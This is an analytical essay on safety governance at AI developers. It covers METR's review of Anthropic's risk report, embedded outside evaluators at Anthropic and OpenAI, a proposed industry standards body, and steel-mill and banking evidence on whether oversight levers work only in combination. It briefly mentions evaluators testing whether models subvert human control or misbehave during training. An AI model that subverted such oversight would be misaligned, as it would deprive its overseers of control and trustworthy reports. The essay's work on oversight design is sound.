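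Outside scorecards cover more companies but have no power to demand records. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's index can still produce claims that outsiders can check. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as pre-release testers of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Outsiders could ask those groups to confirm this, but they may have nobody outside the company to ask about a claim that its safety committee can stop a launch.

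### METR's review of a risk report

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic shows what an outsider can find with limited access. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement, discussed it in a shared Slack channel, and provided the questions from an internal survey.

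Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

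Five employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered this a significant error and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. But METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Such findings are useful because a company can reach the right answer by a method that will fail on a stronger model.

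The review also had serious limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, so it couldn't fully judge whether Anthropic had put pressure on those employees. It didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it made no redactions. The review began on 6 March and was published on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover.

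### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic, and Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Such access would go well beyond earlier practice. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests reveal little about how a company makes decisions. Even after the Hugging Face breach, the three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI.

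On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier still need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing a single chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

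OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, the AI testing groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models subvert human control | Can't freely interview staff |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | The first assessment covers only that run |
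| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyses model internals and helps to fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage anyone who wanted to report that a manager had overruled a safety finding. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that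 it expected to deepen the relationships.

Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know which questions OpenAI wouldn't let Apollo answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

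The deeper access at Anthropic has already produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

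This estimate bears on one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic still interprets its own policy, but it now has to do so with an outside estimate made public.

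### Who pays

Anthropic didn't pay METR for the assessment but gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a much clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

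Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This is sensible, but a large consulting contract could influence an evaluator just as much. Goodfire's independence is also uncertain. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

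### The proposed standards body

A standards body could set common terms for all these arrangements. Hassabis proposed one in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

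SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, clarify what developers' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers.

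Accreditation could be SAFA's most useful function, because a developer couldn't pick a friendly firm and call it an auditor. But SAFA's independence would need protection. Its possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could help set the standards for accrediting METR, and Christiano could advise on standards for a company he oversees. It isn't clear from reports on the plan who would fund SAFA. FINRA is funded by the firms it regulates, but it has legal powers over them. A voluntary body would have much less leverage over a member that threatened to leave.

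### Secrecy, capture and box-ticking

Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or information useful to attackers. This concern is reasonable for model architecture or security weaknesses, but much weaker for structural levers, since nobody could learn how to build a model from the number of launches a committee delayed. Belfield suggests giving the public limited information and trusted bodies, such as governments, the full details. For instance, a company could publish its safety compute share as a single percentage while an auditor kept the job logs confidential. Launch dates are commercially sensitive for a while, but the company could publish committee minutes a year later.

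Capture is the risk that evaluators go easy on a developer because they need its cooperation. METR has been unusually open about this risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. To protect its working relationships, METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still have blocked the review. Capture seems to be a matter of degree, and it would probably lessen if someone other than management chose the evaluator.

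Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the trustees requested a review and chose the reviewer themselves, they would get technical advice from someone who didn't owe the job to the executives.

Audits could still become a formality, like the decoupled policies that look good on paper but change little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make embedded evaluators mandatory, but requiring access wouldn't by itself make a developer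 act on a bad report.

There may also be too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people probably can't check everything a developer's models do, but checking the levers takes far less work. If a safety committee met monthly and produced 100 pages of papers each time, one auditor reading 120 pages a day could read a year's papers in ten working days. The auditor could then list every case in which management rejected safety advice, and the company could have 30 days to publish an answer to each.

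## Whether levers work alone or only in combination

An auditor's list of rejected safety advice changes little if nobody can act on it, and a committee that can stop a launch may never do it without seeing such a list. Levers like these are complements. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) traces the theory of complements in organisations to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who defined them as activities where doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. Two levers are therefore complements if adding the second improves a company's safety more when the first is already in place.

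Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the reduction in risk, where *a* is 1 if the company has lever A and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* does the same for lever B. The levers are complements if

*S*(1, 1) − *S*(1, 0) > *S*(0, 1) − *S*(0, 0)

The left side is what B adds when A is present, and the right side is what B adds without A. If the left side is smaller, the levers are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the effects add up, and leaving the other levers out of the formula for scoring a single lever doesn't make it less accurate.

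Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans ten launches it ought to stop. Its own staff would recognise the danger in one, and independent testers would in eight. Management calls off 10% of the launches it is warned about, while a committee with a veto would stop 90%. The table shows how many of the ten launches the company would stop on average.

| | No veto | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
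| No independent testing | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent testing | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The veto alone adds 0.8, testing alone adds 0.7, and the two together add 7.1. The combined effect is larger than the sum because a launch stops only if somebody recognises the danger and somebody acts on it.

A company that tried the veto for two years, dropped it, and then tried testing for two years would probably conclude that neither works. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) describes the same problem in ordinary businesses, where a firm that experiments with one or two policies at a time may never find a better combination.

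### Thirty-six steel lines

Steel mills are a good place to look for complements because many of them do the same job with similar machines. A finishing line in a mill unrolls a coil of steel, treats the sheet and rolls it up again, usually with seven or eight operators. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, compared 36 of these lines owned by 17 American companies. They measured uptime, the percentage of scheduled time that a line was running, and had an average of about five years of monthly figures per line.

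They visited the mills, interviewed managers, workers and union officials, and recorded 26 management practices. A statistical procedure then scored each line from traditional to innovative, and natural gaps in the scores divided the lines into four groups. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* gives the results:

| Group | Main practices | Share of lines in 1992 | Uptime compared with traditional lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
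| Traditional | None of the new practices | 17% | — |
| Some | Regular communication with staff, and formal teams that few workers take part in | 42% | +2.4 points |
| Many | Also skills training and wide participation in teams | 31% | +3.6 points |
| Full system | Also broad incentive pay, careful hiring, job rotation and job security | 11% | +6.2 points |

The full system was worth about $173,000 a month at one line for which the researchers had detailed costs. Adopting a single practice by itself had no effect on productivity, according to an earlier version of the study (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1995).

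The practices might need each other. Operators often know how to make a production line run better, but they may keep quiet if an idea could cost a colleague's job, so teams that collect ideas work better when jobs are secure. Some workers are tempted to let others do the work when a bonus is shared, so group bonuses work better with careful hiring and regular meetings.

But the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Lines with only some of the practices still got about two fifths of the full gain. The 6.2-point gain also doesn't prove complementarity by itself, because seven unrelated practices worth 0.9 points each would add up to about the same. The argument depends on the finding that single practices did nothing. As Klein (2007) explains in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, it is hard to estimate what any one practice contributes when companies adopt practices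 in clusters. When Ichniowski and Shaw presented their work, the economist Ariel Pakes suggested modelling each practice separately to see whether they were complementary.

Well-run lines may also have been more likely to adopt the new practices. The researchers checked this by comparing lines with themselves before and after a change, and found gains of 2.5 and 3.5 points for the two intermediate groups, almost the same as the earlier estimates. Permanent differences between lines therefore can't explain those gains. But no line switched to the full system during the study, so the estimate for that group, the most important one, comes only from comparing different lines.

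Nearly all the lines with the full system were either new or old lines that new owners had reopened with new staff. Robert Crandall, who commented on the paper, pointed out that reopened mills generally had new labour agreements with more flexible staffing, which could explain part of the difference. So the study is fairly good evidence that a group of practices can work better than none, and weaker evidence that having the complete set brings an extra gain.

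### Bundles in other industries

Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 studies of complements in organisations. Of the 29 that compared whole systems, 24 found complementarity throughout. Of the 44 that tested particular combinations of two or three elements, only 19 did, 20 had mixed results, and five found none. Three of these 44 each tested four to ten pairs of personnel practices and found only one complementary pair.

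Ennen and Richter think complementarity mostly emerges in whole systems, so a test of one pair can miss it. They also accept that the result partly depends on the method. A less favourable reading is that whole-system studies are an easier test, since a company with ten useful practices should outperform one with none even if the practices don't interact. Their review can't fully separate these explanations.

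An experiment in Tanzanian schools avoids much of this problem. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) compared schools that got grants, teacher incentives, both or neither, the same two-by-two design as in the veto example. After two years, grants alone had not raised test scores, and there was some evidence that incentives alone had. The two together raised scores by significantly more than the sum of their separate effects. The result shows that grants can be wasted if nobody has a reason to use them well.

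A practice that seems to work alone may depend on another that is easy to overlook. Ichniowski and Shaw (2009), in *Insider Econometrics*, describe a company that replaces car windscreens, where output per worker rose 44% after it switched from hourly pay to payment per windscreen. The company had recently installed software that recorded each worker's output, so the new pay scheme did not operate alone. They also discuss 34 smaller steel mills, where problem-solving teams raised productivity more on lines making complicated products than on those making simple ones. A practice's effect can thus depend on the type of work as well as on other practices.

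Bundles can also do harm. *The hidden costs of high performance work practices* (Frick, Goetzen and Simmons, 2013) studied 25 production units at a German steel plant from 1992 to 2001 and found that teamwork and performance pay encouraged workers to produce more at the expense of quality. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, and adding a second practice that rewards the same measured output wouldn't solve it.

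### Five pairs at AI developers

The case for combining levers at AI developers has to rest on how the levers work and on individual examples, which is weaker evidence than the steel study.

**A veto and independent testing** are probably a strong pair because each does something the other can't. A committee with a veto may still approve a dangerous model if it sees only the product team's evidence and that evidence looks fine. Independent testers can find the danger, but management can launch anyway if nobody has a veto. The dispute over Bard shows how little protection testing gives in that case, since reviewers recommended blocking the launch but their advice may never have reached the people who approved it.

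**A board and its own source of information.** Cautious directors can't object to a launch they don't know about, as OpenAI's board found with ChatGPT. But directors who are loyal to the chief executive may not use the better information that a direct line from the evaluators gives them. Information could also help a board win the staff's support in a dispute, and OpenAI's directors lacked that support in 2023.

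**Reserved compute and allocation rights.** A safety team gets whichever is smaller, the compute the company has reserved for it or the compute it can actually claim. If the company reserves 20 units but executives release only 2, doubling the reserve to 40 adds nothing, while letting the team claim its full 20 adds 18. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have had this problem. A team can also have the opposite problem, with priority in the queue but a limit of 2 units. The two levers are better treated as one, and there is little reason to adopt either alone.

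**Clawback and incident reporting.** The executive in the earlier example gains $5 million from an early launch. If the chance of losing it again is 2%, the expected loss is only $100,000. Raising the forfeiture to $25 million increases the expected loss to $500,000, while raising the chance of detection to 20% instead increases it to $1 million. Doing both increases it to $5 million, enough to cancel the gain. However, a larger forfeiture also gives the executive more reason to suppress reports, which could lower the chance of detection again. The two levers reinforce each other only if reports go to someone the executive doesn't control.

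**Disclosure and a penalty.** A regulator can't penalize a breach it never learns about. If a breach is disclosed but carries no penalty, the company may ignore it, as xAI did when a coding model failed to meet the company's published limit on lying. The Wall Street evidence fits this pattern. Analysts' bias fell much further at banks that had paid penalties and accepted stricter terms than at banks subject only to general rules. The fine also has to be large. California's maximum of $1 million per violation might not change a decision worth $50 million, even if the breach were certain to be discovered. But heavy fines encourage companies to publish vaguer promises, unless someone else sets the minimum content of those promises.

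### When one lever weakens another

Levers that do the same job are usually substitutes. If two review committees each independently caught 60% of dangerous launches, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), so the second would add 24 percentage points instead of the 60 it would add alone. Ennen and Richter found that different resources were more likely to complement each other than similar ones were. So a developer with one good committee would probably gain more from giving it testers than from creating a second committee.

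Duplication still helps unless people become careless. If each committee relies on the other and its own catch rate falls from 60% to 35%, the two together catch about 58% (1 − 0.65²), slightly less than the 60% that one attentive committee catches.

Something like this may have happened at banks. Many appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, yet their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply, according to *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017). One proposed reason is that the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Another is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Kim Pernell, who worked on the research, suggests that other managers became less careful because the presence of a visible risk officer signalled that someone else was handling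 risk (University of Toronto).

This seems to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with stronger risk management had fewer bad loans. Both findings could be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's seniority and pay, while the research on derivatives concerns the appointment itself. An officer with a title but little power could make other managers less careful without being able to stop them. Derivatives markets were also growing for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the appointments caused.

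At an AI developer, the danger is greatest when a product team believes a safety committee will catch everything, while the committee assumes the product team has done the basic tests. The company could reduce this danger by requiring the product team to sign off on its own tests before the committee reviews the model, and by occasionally planting a known fault to see who notices.

Even when two levers are substitutes, a weaker second one can be worth having as a backup if the first might fail for unrelated reasons. If a committee would stop a profitable but dangerous launch half of the time, and a regulator would independently stop it half of the time, at least one would stop it 75% of the time.

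### Why company comparisons can't settle it

Five levers, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations. METR's list has eleven companies with a published safety framework, so at least 21 combinations have no company. Companies that care about safety also tend to adopt several levers together, which leaves few examples of one lever without the others.

Even a well-balanced sample would be too small. Suppose twelve companies divided evenly among the four cells of a two-by-two table. The estimated interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random variation from all four cells. If σ is the standard deviation of safety among otherwise similar companies, the standard error is

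√(4σ² ÷ 3) ≈ 1.15σ

To be statistically significant, the interaction would have to be very large, about 2.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many companies as detecting a single lever's average effect of the same size. The steel researchers had 36 lines, a shared production process and an outcome they could measure every month. AI developers differ much more from each other, and the catastrophes the levers are meant to prevent have not happened, so researchers cannot measure the levers' effect on them.

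Comparing launches within one company would be better than comparing companies. A developer could take 400 low-risk updates, plant a harmless but detectable fault in each, and randomly assign 100 to each of four procedures: the usual review, independent testing, a veto, or testing and a veto together. If the results matched the first example, the procedures would stop 1%, 8%, 9% and 72% of their updates, respectively. The interaction would be 56 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. The trial would be cheap, but it would be weaker evidence of whether a committee would stand up to a chief executive over the company's most valuable model.

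Laws that introduce levers in stages could also help show whether levers work alone or only in combination. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* examines US rules that require listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Researchers can compare banks just above and just below the higher threshold to see what the officer adds when a bank already has a committee. There are too few AI developers to use the same method, but a law could introduce embedded evaluators at different dates.

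OpenAI provides a rough comparison between one lever alone and two together. Its committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, and its embedded evaluators arrived in November 2026. If the committee starts to delay more launches and cites the evaluators' findings, that would be some evidence that the two levers are complements. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published the reasons for delays both before and after the evaluators arrived.

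### The smallest sets that could work

How many levers a company needs depends on its leaders. In the first example, management called off only 10% of the launches it was warned about. If cooperative leaders called off 80%, independent testing alone would stop 6.4 of the ten dangerous launches. Adding a veto would raise this only to 7.2, because cooperative leaders mainly need to find out about dangers in time.

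Such a company therefore needs only independent testers, who can claim enough compute when they need it, and a rule that large training runs, internal use and releases wait for the test results. Its leaders can keep the final decision. The company doesn't strictly need a clawback or a new board, though a veto is sensible because leaders can change their minds or leave. Google, for example, held back Meena in 2020 but hurried Bard out about three years later.

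Resistant leaders will look for the weakest part of any arrangement, so a company that has them needs at least four parts:

- Testers whom management can't choose, and whose findings it can't edit.
- A veto that covers training and internal use as well as release, and that blocks the decision until its holders approve.
- Veto holders whom the executives can't remove or replace.
- An outside authority that learns of breaches, can impose a serious penalty, and must consent before the company weakens the rules.

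Without the testers, the veto holders won't know when to refuse. Without the veto, executives can ignore the testers' findings, and if it covers only releases, they can still use the model internally. If executives control the committee's seats, they can wait for a more obliging committee, and without the outside authority they can rewrite the rules. Workers at one steel mill recognized this last problem. They didn't believe their contract's job guarantee because the company would renegotiate the contract the following spring.

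This list leaves out pay and reserved compute. A pay clawback works only if the board is willing to use it, so it adds little until the third part is in place. Reserved compute matters if testers can't get compute elsewhere, but it can't stop a launch.

The parts' chances of working multiply, so effort is usually best spent on the weakest one. If three parts each work 90% of the time and the fourth works 20% of the time, all four work together about 15% of the time. Raising the weak part to 40% doubles that to 29%, whereas making one of the strong parts perfect raises it only to 16%. These figures assume that the parts fail independently, which is optimistic when the same executives are trying to make them all fail.

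OpenAI and Anthropic each have levers that the other lacks. OpenAI has a committee with the power to halt releases and an agreement with California that it can't end alone, but its embedded evaluators have limited access. Anthropic has given METR much deeper access and has directors whom its founders can't remove, but no publicly known rule requires its launches to wait for the board's approval. Each could get closer to the full set by adopting the levers that the other already has.

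Resistant leaders are unlikely to accept all four parts voluntarily, so timing matters. Full systems appeared almost only at new steel lines and at old ones reopened under new owners. Lines that had operated continuously rarely made large changes unless they faced closure. AI developers may likewise be easiest to change when they are being founded or when they need something from a government. OpenAI made its commitments on the committee's powers in October 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its reorganisation.
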